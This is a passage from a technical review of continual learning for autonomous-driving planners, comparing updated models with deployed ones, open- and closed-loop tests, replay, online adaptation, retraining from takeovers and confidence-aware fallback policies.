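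Each planner was trained with each method three times, for a total of 24 runs. Two of the three runs used the same group order with different random seeds, and the third reversed the order. The seed determines random parts of training, such as the order of samples within each group.

The main test ran the planners in closed loop on 56 simulated 20-second scenes, eight from each group. In one setting, other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the planner did. In the other, vehicles adjusted their speed to the traffic ahead. nuPlan's closed-loop score rates how well a planner drove from 0 to 1. Separately, a planner passed a scene if it caused no collision, stayed on the drivable area, kept to the right direction of travel and made at least a fifth of the expected progress. With recorded traffic, the deployed PlanTF scored 0.528 and passed 32 of the 56 scenes, while the deployed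 Diffusion Planner scored 0.823 and passed 48. The results below are for recorded traffic unless otherwise stated.

### Why a release check needs the deployed model

Researchers usually measure forgetting with backward transfer. For each group of training data, they take the model's score on that group after the last update and subtract its score from just after it trained on the group. They then average the differences over every group except the last, which no later update could have affected. A negative average means the model has forgotten something.

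Backward transfer does not count performance that a model loses on a group of scenarios while training on that group. Suppose a deployed planner scores 0.80 at junctions, drops to 0.60 after training on new junction data, and stays at 0.60 through all later updates. Its backward transfer for junctions is zero, even though the updated planner is much worse there than the one it would replace.

The comparison that matters for a release is therefore between the new version and the deployed one. For a single group, that difference has two parts: the change from the deployed model to the version that has just trained on the group, and the change from that version to the final one. The second part is always zero for the last of the seven groups, so averaging over all seven gives

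change from the deployed model = change at learning + 6/7 × backward transfer.

Averaged over PlanTF's 12 runs, the figures are

−0.130 + 6/7 × (−0.007) ≈ −0.136.

Li and colleagues report −0.135, and the small difference comes from rounding. The 95% interval for backward transfer runs from −0.096 to +0.086, so a researcher who looked only at that measure would find no detectable forgetting, even though the planner had lost about a quarter of its original score.

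By contrast, Diffusion Planner's score fell mainly because of forgetting. In the main run with adapters, it ended 0.505 below the deployed model, and its backward transfer was −0.517. By the same formula, about 0.06 points of the drop occurred while it was learning each group, and 0.44 came from later forgetting. A comparison with the deployed model detects both kinds of loss.

### Cases lost behind a steady average

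A model can also start failing many scenes it used to pass while its average barely changes. PlanTF's backward transfer is based on 576 comparisons (48 scenes in each of 12 runs). From when PlanTF learned a group to the end of the run, 116 passes became failures and 117 failures became passes. The result changed in 40% of the comparisons, but the net change was one extra pass.

Engineers can find such cases by counting pass-to-fail changes, the scenes that the deployed model passed and the update fails. Over the same 12 runs, PlanTF's final versions had 146 pass-to-fail changes and 56 fail-to-pass changes. The results also varied considerably between updates. For each of the 32 scenes that the deployed PlanTF had passed in the main run with full fine-tuning, at least one of the seven successive versions failed.

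Some of this variation is due to chance in training. Two PlanTF runs that differed only in their random seed had different outcomes on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes, depending on the update method. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of lost passes with the number that a change of seed produces. This comparison helps researchers choose between update methods, but it is less useful to a company about to release a particular version, because a failure that arose by chance in training will still be in every car that receives that version.

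The researchers also held out an eighth group, high-speed driving, and never trained on it during the updates. Diffusion Planner with replay forgot little about the seven groups it trained on, and the error of its planned paths rose by an average of 0.3 m. On high-speed driving, the error rose from 4.7 m to 7.9 m, which a test set drawn only from the new data would not have shown. More than half of that increase came with the first update, and part of it may come from a technical difference between the published weights and the ones the researchers trained. The planner still passed all eight high-speed scenes in closed loop, with a slightly lower score.

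### No measurable gain over the deployed planners

The 24 runs, two measures and two kinds of simulated traffic give 96 comparisons between a final version and the deployed model. The 95% interval was not wholly above zero in any of them. All 48 estimates for PlanTF were negative, even though its starting version was weak enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

The table gives closed-loop scores from the main runs, first on the original 56 scenes and then on a larger set of 630 that includes them.

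| Version | PlanTF, 56 scenes | PlanTF, 630 scenes | Diffusion Planner, 56 scenes | Diffusion Planner, 630 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 0.528 | 0.551 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.310 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.434 | 0.318 | 0.330 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.496 | 0.828 | 0.820 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.832 | 0.829 |

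Fifty-six scenes are too few to rule out small gains. Li and colleagues calculated that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a score change of about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. It could easily have missed a gain of 0.05.

The larger set of scenes makes an undetected gain from updating less likely. On the 56 scenes, Diffusion Planner with replay or projection seemed to match the deployed model. On the 630, both versions did slightly worse than it, and the one with replay passed 547 scenes, compared with 558 for the deployed model. The researchers give no intervals for the larger set, so these small deficits could be due to chance. They also chose the extra scenes from the same development data that had informed the benchmark's design, so the 630 scenes are not an independent test. Neither problem is enough to explain the large losses in the table.

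### Open-loop checks would have approved worse planners

In open-loop tests, Li and colleagues measured the average distance between the planner's path and the one the human driver took. PlanTF's final version did better than the deployed one on this measure in 6 of the 12 runs, but it scored lower than the deployed one in closed-loop tests in all 12.

In the main run with replay, for example, the planner's average distance from human paths fell from 3.56 m to 3.03 m, but its closed-loop score also fell, from 0.528 to 0.454. It failed nine scenes that the deployed version had passed and passed only five that the deployed version had failed. With so few scenes, the drop in this one run could be due to chance. The 12 runs together are stronger evidence, although they are not independent because they all use the same scenes and starting model.

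A company that released every update that reduced open-loop error would have approved those six versions of PlanTF, each of which failed between 7 and 12 of the 32 scenes that the deployed version passed. The same rule could also block an improvement. In the main run with adapters, PlanTF's last update increased open-loop error by 1.56 m on scenes from the other six groups. But its closed-loop score on those scenes rose by 0.226, and it passed 13 scenes it had previously failed while still passing all those it had passed before.

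An open-loop test misses small errors that grow once the car follows the path, and it can also penalise a safe path for being far from the human's. For example, a car that starts braking a second earlier than the human driver did will be several metres behind the recorded position a few seconds later.

Open-loop error revealed the worst failures. When Diffusion Planner collapsed in the main run with adapters, its average error rose from 2.98 m to 11.17 m. Li and colleagues therefore suggest using open-loop tests to detect a collapse and closed-loop tests to decide whether to release a model. But closed-loop results depend on the simulator. Simulations with recorded traffic and those with reacting traffic led to different verdicts in 12 of 48 comparisons between a final version and the deployed model.

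### One damaging update, and what prevented it

A single group of data caused most of Diffusion Planner's collapse. In the main run with adapters, the planner still scored about 0.785 after training on six groups, and the drop from 0.823 was too small to be statistically clear. Training on the last group, "stationary in traffic", then lowered its score by 0.468, to 0.318. The final model passed 22 scenes, compared with 48 for the deployed model.

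The group increased the open-loop error on the other six groups by similar amounts wherever it came in the sequence: 8.2 m when it came last, 9.3 m when it came first, and 9.9 m when it came fourth in an additional run. When the researchers cut every group to 10,000 samples in another run, this group still added 3.9 m, about seven times as much as any other, so its size can't be the whole explanation. The training recipe may have contributed. The published Diffusion Planner uses a running average of its parameters over many training steps, which smooths out sudden changes. Li and colleagues updated the planner without this averaging and did not test whether it would have prevented the collapse.

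With replay, the planner ended the same sequence at 0.828. By then it was training on the new data plus 3,072 stored samples, about 1% of the samples in the six earlier groups. Replay did not help when the stationary group came first, because no samples had been stored yet, and the planner's performance collapsed just as it had without replay.

Adapters alone did not prevent forgetting. Training on the stationary group harmed performance on the other groups 1.75 to 2 times as much with adapters as with full fine-tuning, even though the original planner stayed frozen. Changing few parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, because the planner's signals all pass through the adapters. LoRA, another method that trains a small number of added parameters, did somewhat better, but the planner's score still fell to 0.527.

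Gradient projection held the score at 0.832, though this may be partly because it leaves the adapters little freedom to change. Each adapter compresses the planner's internal signal into 16 numbers and then expands it. The method stores up to 16 directions that mattered for earlier groups and blocks changes along them, so it soon blocks nearly every change to the expanding layer. When the researchers widened the adapters but kept the limit of 16 directions, the final open-loop error rose from 3.9 m to 5.3 m with 32 numbers and 5.7 m with 64, still about half the error without projection. The operator of a fleet that receives updates for years would have to either raise the limit, which leaves less room to learn, or let more of the old behaviour change.

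For PlanTF, no single update caused most of the decline, and the methods meant to reduce forgetting helped less. Replay scored higher than plain adapters at the end of all three runs, but still lower than the deployed model.

The order of the groups affected the ranking of the update methods much more than the random seed did. Li and colleagues compared rankings with a coefficient that is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The coefficient averaged 0.95 for PlanTF and 0.84 for Diffusion Planner between the two seeds, but was 0.41 and −0.03, respectively, between the forward and reverse orders.

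Replay's measured advantage depended on the order of the updates. With the stationary group last, Diffusion Planner with replay finished 0.51 ahead of plain adapters in one run and 0.46 ahead in the other. In reverse order it finished only 0.01 ahead, because the update after the stationary group had undone most of the damage both with and without replay. Someone who scored only the final versions in reverse order would conclude that replay hardly mattered, but a company that released every version would already have sent the damaged one to its cars.

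### Driving models that forget rare objects

Some newer driving models start from a vision-language model, which has learned from a broad collection of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Developers hope this general knowledge will help the car in situations missing from its driving data. They then train the model further on road scenes, which can erase some of that knowledge.

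To measure forgetting, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, built a test from 1,000 images of rare road scenes. They used software to count how often each kind of object appeared across 15 data sources and selected the images with the rarest combinations. People then checked the selected images. Each tested model had to name the important objects in an image. A separate language model compared the answer with a reference description and gave one point for each object clearly identified, half a point for a vague mention and nothing for an omission. The retention rate is the average score after driving training divided by the average score before it.

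Nine published driving models could be compared with their original models, and their retention ranged from about a quarter to three-quarters. RecogDrive-8B had the highest retention, but its score for noticing objects still fell from 55.2 to 41.3 out of 100. Its score on questions about traffic rose from 42.4 to 45.5, so a test limited to those questions would have shown only an improvement.

Mao and colleagues also trained one small vision-language model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, in several ways. Their own method freezes the original parameters, selects extra prompt text to suit the question, and activates different sets of added parameters for different kinds of scene.

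| Training | Noticing objects | Retention | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | | 28.7 |
| All parameters | 23.6 | 64% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 65% | 22.3 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 29.0 | 79% | 41.0 |

In this comparison, LoRA and full training caused almost equal forgetting, although LoRA has a reputation for limiting it and Mao and colleagues describe LoRA as retaining more knowledge than full training. LoRA also made the model worse at traffic questions. Their own method did best on both measures, but it still lost a fifth of the original score.

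The researchers also argue that varied training data reduce forgetting. Published models trained on many sources did retain more, but they also differ in size and design. A fairer comparison uses ImpromptuVLA, a driving model that started from the same Qwen2.5VL-3B and had 68% retention. Using the new method on ImpromptuVLA's training data raised retention to 76%, and switching to the researchers' more varied data raised it to 79%. Most of the improvement, 8 of 11 percentage points, therefore came from the method.

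These scores all measure written answers about still images. A driving model that no longer mentions a rock in its description may still steer around it, and training on short driving answers could shorten a model's descriptions without making it worse at detecting objects. The language model that did the scoring came from the same family as the one that drafted the reference descriptions, but other language models ranked the driving models in nearly the same order. The study also compares each driving model with the general model it came from, so it measures forgetting caused by the initial driving training, not by later updates to a driving model already in service.

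### Replay in prediction and object detection

The strongest results for replay come from models that predict where other vehicles will go. In *H2C*, a predictor learned up to eight road locations in the United States, China and Germany, one after another, and forecast a vehicle's position three seconds ahead. It saw each new sample only once. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times with the samples in a different order.

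Without any protection against forgetting, the predictor's miss rate at the first location, an intersection, rose from 21.6% after training there to 50.4% after it had also trained on two roundabouts. A prediction counted as a miss if it fell outside a set distance from the vehicle's true position.

H2C limits forgetting by replaying samples from a small store of old data. Half of the stored samples are chosen at random, and the other half are chosen because they would change the model in different ways. With 2,000 stored samples, about 0.8% of the total, H2C reduced the average miss rate over eight locations from 32.5% to 5.1%. Training on all eight locations together gave 4.1%.

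The choice of stored samples matters because purely random selection keeps few samples from places with little data. In one comparison, the miss rate of a method with random storage rose by 38 percentage points at the first intersection, but by only 13 at a roundabout with twice as much data. With H2C, the miss rate rose by about one point at each location.

The paper reports that H2C reduces forgetting by 22.71% on average, but this is a fall of 22.71 percentage points in the miss-rate version of backward transfer. It also reports an average reduction of 5.26 m in the distance version, but that is the sum over the four sets of experiments, and the average is about 1.3 m.

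H2C even outperformed training on all the data together in three of the four sets. But the combined training went through the data only once, while H2C could reuse its stored samples many times. Combined training might have done better with more passes.

Replay probably looks better here than in *ContinualDrive* partly because the predictor learned all its locations during the experiment, so H2C could store samples from all of them. *ContinualDrive* started with planners that already had abilities from earlier training, and its replay stored none of that earlier data. Backward transfer also suits H2C better as a measure, since there was no deployed model to compare with. However, the tests were all open loop, and the researchers left the effect on a car's own planning to future work.

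Replay has also given encouraging results in object detection. In *VLM-C4L*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tried to train detectors to handle glare and fog without getting worse in ordinary conditions. They had only 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog, which they mixed with about 10,000 ordinary images chosen to represent the original data. After each training round, they added the rare images on which the detector was least consistent to the stored set for use in later rounds. They report detection scores in glare and fog close to those in normal conditions.

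Hu and colleagues chose replay partly for practical reasons. For a penalty method, identifying which parameters matter took 48 to 72 hours on eight processors, and giving each new condition its own parameters could make the model more than 1.5 times as large. Their detection scores are averages over images, so a detector could match its old score while missing objects it used to find.

### Could better training avoid the loss?

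One objection to *ContinualDrive* is that no careful company would train on one kind of scene at a time. It could shuffle all the new data together and train once, so that no kind of scene overwrites another. Li and colleagues tested this approach with the same deployed planners and the same amount of training.

| Closed-loop score, 56 scenes | Deployed model | One group at a time | All groups together |
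|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, full fine-tuning | 0.528 | 0.258 | 0.480 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 0.528 | 0.378 | 0.459 |
| Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning | 0.823 | 0.538 | 0.742 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 0.823 | 0.318 | 0.822 |

Joint training recovered between about half and nearly all of the loss, so training on the groups in sequence caused much of it. But none of the jointly trained planners scored higher than the deployed one, so the new data did not improve driving even without sequential training.

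One possible reason is that the joint runs combined the seven new groups without adding back the deployed planners' original training data. PlanTF's starting version had trained on 300,000 samples, and only 23,298 of the new samples were among them. A planner could therefore still lose abilities that depended on the missing data. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a company that had kept its original data included it.

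The other possible reason is that the planners were learning to imitate recorded human driving, which doesn't necessarily make them drive better. Both joint versions of PlanTF had lower average errors against the recorded paths than the deployed version (3.23 m and 2.95 m, compared with 3.56 m), yet both drove worse in closed loop. AutoVLA showed a similar pattern, with more collisions after open-loop training. If this is the main reason, storing more old data would reduce forgetting without producing much improvement.

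A different update method might also do better. Li and colleagues ran 18 further sequences with LoRA, and four ended level with the deployed planner or slightly above it, by at most 0.022. None of those four ended with the stationary group. Differences this small are well within the uncertainty of a 56-scene test, and the researchers did not run the LoRA versions on the larger set. These runs show that updating doesn't always cause a loss, but they don't establish that it produces a gain.

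The new data also came from ordinary human driving in one public collection, sorted by scene type rather than by date. A company choosing data for an update would instead look for situations its own cars had handled badly. An update aimed at known failures has more room to improve the model, but it may also carry more risk of forgetting because such data are few and unusual.

In the experiment, each update also started from the previous version, even when that version was much worse than the deployed model. An acceptance test like the one for the automated buses would have rejected the collapsed Diffusion Planner and kept the old one in service. But across the eight main runs, Li and colleagues tested 52 distinct versions, including all the intermediate ones, and none was measurably better in closed loop than the deployed model. A company that required a measurable improvement on those 56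 scenes would therefore have rejected every version. If it had required only that a version not be measurably worse, it would have accepted Diffusion Planner with replay, which passed 11 fewer scenes than the deployed model on the larger set.

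## Experiments with learning from live data

The planners in *ContinualDrive* trained on ordinary human driving and gained little from it. Other researchers have instead trained driving models on situations the models encounter or mistakes they make in operation. Some update the models while they run, and others retrain them offline before they drive again.

### Updating a planner when it is uncertain

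Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoPSF*, tested full online learning on SparseDrive, a driving model that detects nearby objects, predicts where they will go, and proposes several paths for the car with a probability for each. EvoPSF works in five steps:

1. The software computes the entropy of the path probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p. This is low when one path has nearly all the probability and high when the paths are equally likely.
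2. If H reaches 1.7779, just under the value for six equally likely paths, an update begins.
3. The software picks the 35 objects to which the planner gave the most weight.
4. In the next frame, it compares the predicted position of each object with the position that the model's own detector now reports. It ignores detections with a confidence of 0.5 or less.
5. It adds up the errors and changes the parameters by a very small step to reduce them.

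Nobody has to label the data, because the next frame shows where each object went. Jin and colleagues reason that bad plans often come from bad predictions, so correcting the predictions should improve the plans.

The experiments used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, each about 20 seconds long. The model was trained in one city and tested in the other, with and without updates. Updating lowered the collision rate of the planned paths from 0.20% to 0.18% in Boston and from 0.38% to 0.34% in Singapore. In artificial rain, the rate fell from 0.149% to 0.128%. In artificial fog and snow, where the rate was several times higher, it fell by only 0.014 percentage points.

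The gains in this experiment are small and come from open-loop tests, in which no vehicle drove, so they don't show how a car would behave if its planner changed during a journey.

### Fine-tuning a controller on a small car

Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, let a network keep learning while it steered a physical 1:10-scale car along a taped line on a laboratory floor. The network had first learned to copy human drivers from about 500,000 frames from an event camera, which records changes in brightness rather than whole pictures.

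The car then learned by reinforcement, which means that it received a numerical reward for driving well. The reward was higher when the car stayed near the line, pointed along it and steered smoothly. A second network, the critic, estimated the total reward still to come. After every step the software calculated

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received, V is the critic's estimate, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the critic expected 10, the car receives 1, and the critic now expects 7. Then δ = 1 + 6.93 − 10 = −2.07, so the last step went worse than expected. The software keeps a fading record of how each parameter influenced recent actions, and uses it to make those actions less likely. A positive δ makes them more likely.

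Lemmel and colleagues tried three pretrained versions of each of two network types. Over ten laps of fine-tuning, the reward for most versions fell at first and then rose above its starting level. The researchers attribute the early drop to the critic, which started with random parameters. A person watched throughout and steered the car back when it strayed.

The researchers also added a constant error of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, to the steering to imitate a mechanical change. The paper says that the reward then returned to about its initial level, but its figures contradict this.

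| Disturbance | Reward on last lap before | First full lap after | Best lap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering error | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 |
| Steering error, second run | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 |
| Steering error and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 |

Even the best later lap recovered only 47%, 27% and 12% of the lost reward in the three runs.

In a similar test in a simulated racing game, average rewards were higher after fine-tuning for all three network types tested. But the results varied widely, and the best average reward was 143 with a standard deviation of 502. Two of the three types also had negative rewards before the steering changed, so some of the improvement may have come from further training rather than adapting to the fault.

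### Retraining bus planners after takeovers

Yang and colleagues' bus system, DTCCL, retrains each planner in the cloud and does not update it while the bus is driving. The data came from full-size buses on real routes. The onboard software logged a takeover when 20 frames of manual driving followed 30 frames of automated driving. Many takeovers were unrelated to the planner, so Yang and colleagues replayed every takeover in simulation and kept 756 cases in which the planner consistently failed.

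The starting planner had learned from about a million samples of human driving. The researchers compared it with three retrained versions in closed-loop simulation, using more than 2,500 scenes of past takeovers. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Planner | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 44.56 | 94.61 | 98.64 | 41.08 |
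| Retrained on the takeovers | 51.53 | 94.49 | 99.16 | 44.50 |
| Retrained with safe variants added | 51.23 | 94.05 | 92.22 | 37.74 |
| Full method, with safe and unsafe variants | 69.66 | 96.48 | 99.02 | 75.42 |

The full method's overall score is 56% higher than the starting planner's and 35% higher than that of direct retraining. The paper reports a 48.6% gain over direct retraining in one place and the same gain over the starting planner in another, but the table supports neither claim. Much of the gain came from higher scores for progress and for leaving more time to avoid a collision, while the collision score rose by less than two points.

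All these scores come from simulation, so they don't show how a bus drives with the new planner. They also cover only scenes in which someone once took over, so the planner could have got worse elsewhere on the route without affecting the scores. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the 756 training cases were among the test scenes.

### Learning from crashes in simulation

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents R2LPL, a method that uses simulation instead of takeovers. It lets a planner make mistakes and then identifies what the planner should have done. The planner chooses among 4,096 fixed four-second paths.

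In each round, the software runs the planner through a set of recorded scenes and marks collisions, departures from the road, near misses and disagreements with the human driver. Like the bus system, it goes back to the moments before each failure, here the last four seconds. At each one, it scores up to 1,024 of the available paths with hand-written rules for safety, progress and comfort. The human's path has the most influence on the choice if the car is still close to where the human was, but only the rules count if the car has strayed far away. The software uses the best path as the new correct answer, or discards the moment if no acceptable path remains. The planner then trains on these corrections, stored corrections from earlier rounds and some of its original data.

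In tests run entirely in simulation, five rounds raised the driving score on 272 difficult nuPlan scenes from 60.67 to 83.51, compared with 85.96 for a replay of the human drivers. When the other simulated vehicles reacted to the car, the score rose from 65.25 to 78.38.

Gong and colleagues scored the planner on the same 272 scenes it had learned from. To check whether it had simply memorised the human driving, they trained the starting planner on the human recordings of those scenes, which raised its score only to 60.79. So the planner hadn't simply copied the human drivers, but its corrections could still be specific to those scenes. The experiment shows that a planner can correct mistakes that somebody has already found, but showing that it drives better elsewhere would require a separate set of scenes.

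The overall score also did not show some changes that matter for a release. After the first round, the collision-avoidance score rose from 75.55 to 91.36, but progress fell from 94.81 to 74.68 because the planner had become cautious. Progress later recovered to 91.80. The collision-avoidance score peaked at 94.85 after round three and fell to 93.20 by round five, although the overall score kept rising. If that drop is more than chance, a company that released the version with the highest overall score would have released one slightly less safe than the version from two rounds earlier.

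### Wrong labels that a model gives itself

EvoPSF trains on labels from its own detector, using a filter to remove uncertain ones. When Jin and colleagues removed the filter, the collision rate in Boston rose from 0.177% to 0.548%, almost three times the rate of the model with no updates. The detector's accuracy score fell from 0.121 to 0.020. Because the detector is part of the model being updated, training on bad labels made its later labels worse.

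The detector was already weak, scoring about 0.12 in Boston after training in Singapore, compared with 0.42 for a version trained and tested on data from both cities. The labels a model generates for itself are therefore least reliable in unfamiliar places, where it most needs to adapt.

Jin and colleagues also tried a simpler method that trains the planner to lower its own entropy. This raises the planner's confidence in its plans but gives it no new information about the road. The collision rate rose in both directions of the test, from 0.20% to 0.22% in Boston and from 0.38% to 0.40% in Singapore.

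A confidence filter works only if the detector is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 labels are wrong, and the filter keeps 80 of the 90 correct ones. If it also keeps one wrong label, about 1% of the remaining labels are wrong. If it keeps five, because the detector is confident about half of its errors, about 6% are wrong. Those errors may well have the same cause, such as low sun, in which case collecting more data will not average them out.

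Discarding every uncertain label also discards unfamiliar scenes, from which a driving model can learn the most. *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive*, by Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, describes a system designed to repair such labels. The system learns from unlabelled video, using estimates of how the filming car moved as labels. Five networks make each estimate, and the system treats a label as uncertain when they disagree widely. It smooths uncertain labels using the moments before and after, removes the worst examples, and stores the most uncertain of the rest for replay.

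After training on ten cities in turn with 3,000 stored samples, their model produced paths with an average error of 0.66 m, compared with 0.76 m for the best of three other continual learning methods. With ten million images from web videos, the errors were closer, at 1.13 m and 1.18 m respectively. The methods also differ in how they choose samples to store, so these figures don't show how much the label repair contributed. One of the filters removes examples that the trained model still fits badly, on the assumption that their labels are wrong. It could also remove correctly labelled examples of unusual emergencies, which might be hard to fit too.

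### Inconsistent takeovers and rare dangers

Takeovers provide better labels than the model itself, but there are few of them. When Yang and colleagues retrained directly on their 756 cases, the overall score rose but the collision score did not. Adding only safe variants made the planner leave the drivable area more often. Performance improved when the planner also learned from unsafe variants, which suggests that a few corrections don't contain enough information about where danger begins.

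Safety drivers also disagree about when to take over. One may brake for a pedestrian at the kerb while another waits to see what the bus does, so the same behaviour can be logged as a failure in one case and as acceptable in another. Replaying takeovers in simulation removes many irrelevant ones, but it can also remove a real failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much inconsistent takeovers harm a planner, so that risk is supported only by reasoning.

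Routine driving can also outweigh rare dangers in the data. Suppose an update reduces a planner's position error by 1 cm in each of 9,999 ordinary scenes and increases it by 50 m in one emergency. The total error falls by about 50 m, so the update counts as an improvement under a training method that minimises average error.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-abstracting continual reinforcement learning for safe, efficient, and comfortable autonomous driving*, argue that this imbalance makes forgetting worse. In their system, separate networks in the cloud learn different driving skills, and another network combines the skills for the conditions the car meets. They tested the system on following another car in a simulation built from real traffic and road-surface data, where it had 34% fewer potentially hazardous events than a standard reinforcement-learning method. The two methods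 differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rare cases.

### Data shaped by the model's own driving

A planner's decisions determine where the car goes and so which data it records. Each update to the planner therefore changes the next batch of data.

Gong and colleagues' experiments show one way this can go wrong. In one version, they trained the planner on situations its own driving had led to, but used the human driver's recorded path as the right answer. The score rose from 60.67 to 67.34 in two rounds, then fell to 63.58 by the fifth. The recorded path was right for the human's position, but a planner that has drifted two metres to the left may have to swerve as no sensible driver would to rejoin it.

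Choosing answers that suited the planner's actual position worked much better, scoring 79.51 after four rounds. But without replay of earlier corrections, the score dropped to 76.17 in the fifth round. The full method, with replay, reached 83.52 in the same comparison. To learn from its own driving, the planner therefore needed both suitable answers and a way to avoid forgetting earlier ones.

A planner could also learn to avoid situations it handles badly. If a robotaxi starts routing around a difficult left turn, takeovers there will stop and the logs will look better, even though the robotaxi is no better at making the turn. None of these experiments tested for this.

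### Deliberately corrupted data

None of these experiments included an attacker. In principle, someone who could influence what a fleet records, or alter the data on its way to the training computers, could influence the next update. Filters that catch accidental errors may not help much, since an attacker can choose data that looks plausible. A system that retrains without human review, as the bus system is meant to, gives people fewer chances to notice tampering.

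Chen and colleagues want cars to check each model they receive from the cloud for transmission errors. This would catch a file damaged in transit, but not a model trained on corrupted data. An acceptance test helps more if its scenes come from a source that an attacker cannot reach. This is a reason to keep some test scenes fixed, even if a company keeps adding fleet data to the rest of its tests.

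### Limits on change, rollback and fallback controllers

The simplest safeguard is to limit how far a model's parameters can change. Lemmel and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the distance between the current parameters and the pretrained ones. The penalty discourages large changes but doesn't prevent them, unlike the fixed range for openpilot's steering lag. EvoPSF relies on very small steps, but its update rule has no term that draws the parameters back towards their starting values, so the changes could add up over a long drive.

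The step size is hard to choose in advance. Lemmel and colleagues found that their method was more sensitive to it than to any other setting, and they ran several searches in simulation, including one over roughly 100 combinations of settings. A developer can run such searches for a known track, but nobody knows which step size will be right for a fault that hasn't happened yet.

Rollback restores the previous parameters when an update goes wrong. This is straightforward for the buses because they have an acceptance test. A model that learns while driving has no such test, so the software has to decide from live performance whether to roll back. Most of the networks on Lemmel and colleagues' small car got worse before they got better. Rolling back at the first drop in performance would have ended the learning too soon, but waiting would have let the car drive badly for longer.

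The car can also carry a second, fixed controller that takes over when the learned one seems unreliable. In the laboratory, the person watching the small car had that job. But a cautious fallback can cause problems too. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) acknowledges that planning for the worst case can leave a car in a deadlock, unable to move. Stopping in the middle of a junction is less safe than stopping in an empty car park.

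### Acting only where the learned policy is confidently better

The fallback can also drive by default, with the learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) taking over occasionally. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, proposed using a learned policy only when a rule-based one seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high.

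Cao, Jiang and colleagues made a stronger claim for a later version in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023). They say that more training always maintains or improves performance, and that the car matches or outperforms its default policy at every stage. They tested this version in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

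A closely related method from the same group shows how such a guarantee can work. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, simulated left turns at a T-junction without traffic lights. Ten networks, each trained on a different random part of the data, estimate how well the turn will go if the car takes a given action now and follows the baseline afterwards. The learned action replaces the baseline's only if

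- the networks' average estimate for it is at least as high,
- a large enough share of the networks rate it higher, and
- the networks have trained on both actions often enough in similar situations.

A standard argument in reinforcement learning explains why this should never do worse than the baseline. Let V(s) be the baseline's expected total reward from situation s, and Q(s, a) the expected total if the car takes action a once and then returns to the baseline. If the rule always picks an action with Q(s, a) ≥ V(s), then

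V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)] ≤ E[r + γQ(s′, a′)] ≤ …

where s′ is the next situation and a′ the action that the rule picks there. Each further step replaces one more baseline decision with one that is at least as good, so the combined policy is at least as good as the baseline.

In the simulation, training raised the combined policy's success rate from 67.2% to 94.8%, and the rate stayed above the baseline's throughout. The learned policy alone did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 training steps. The rule protected the car during that period, an advantage over letting the learned policy drive from the start. Zhou and colleagues warn that real roads may require far more data than one simulated junction.

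The argument uses the true values of V and Q, but the car has only estimates. Zhou and colleagues assume that the estimates approach the true values given enough data and a well-designed training method. They use disagreement between the ten networks as a sign of missing data, but the sign is weak. The variance between the networks was 0.013 in one example with 38 training visits and only 0.017 in another with none. The separate count of training visits helps, but it divides each measurement into steps of a tenth of its range. If positions vary over 50 m, each step is 5 m, so two different gaps in traffic can count as the same situation.

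Rare crashes are harder still. If an action causes a crash once in 10,000 turns, a record of 1,000 turns has a 90% chance of containing no such crash. If the record contains none, neither does any random part of it, and all ten networks may rate the action as safe.

The argument also assumes that the state s includes everything relevant to what happens next. In the experiment, s contained the position, speed and heading of the car and the surrounding vehicles. On a real street, it would not include a child hidden behind a parked van. The estimates describe the traffic in which the data were collected, so a change to a junction's layout could make them wrong without affecting how closely the networks' outputs agree.

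"Better" means a higher reward, and the reward can leave out what matters most. Zhou and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for completing the turn and 0 for either colliding or getting stuck. If the baseline completed 68 of 100 turns, got stuck in 30 and crashed in 2, while the learned policy completed 95 and crashed in 5, the rule would select the learned policy even though it crashed more than twice as often. A heavy penalty for collisions can fix this, but the guarantee would still cover only the total reward.

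Repeated checks also make it harder for software to judge "confidently" that a policy is better. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size doesn't depend on the data. If someone keeps checking and stops when the result looks good, the stated confidence level no longer holds. If each of 20 independent checks had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a policy that is no better, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 64%. Zhou and colleagues set their thresholds by hand, so their rule has no stated error rate.

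Finally, the rule allows an action only after the networks have data about it, but the car collects those data by taking the action. The car could try uncertain actions in simulation and crash without hurting anyone. A strict version of the rule would prevent it from trying them on a public road, so the data would have to come from simulation or supervised tests.

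## Field trials of systems that learn or adapt in operation

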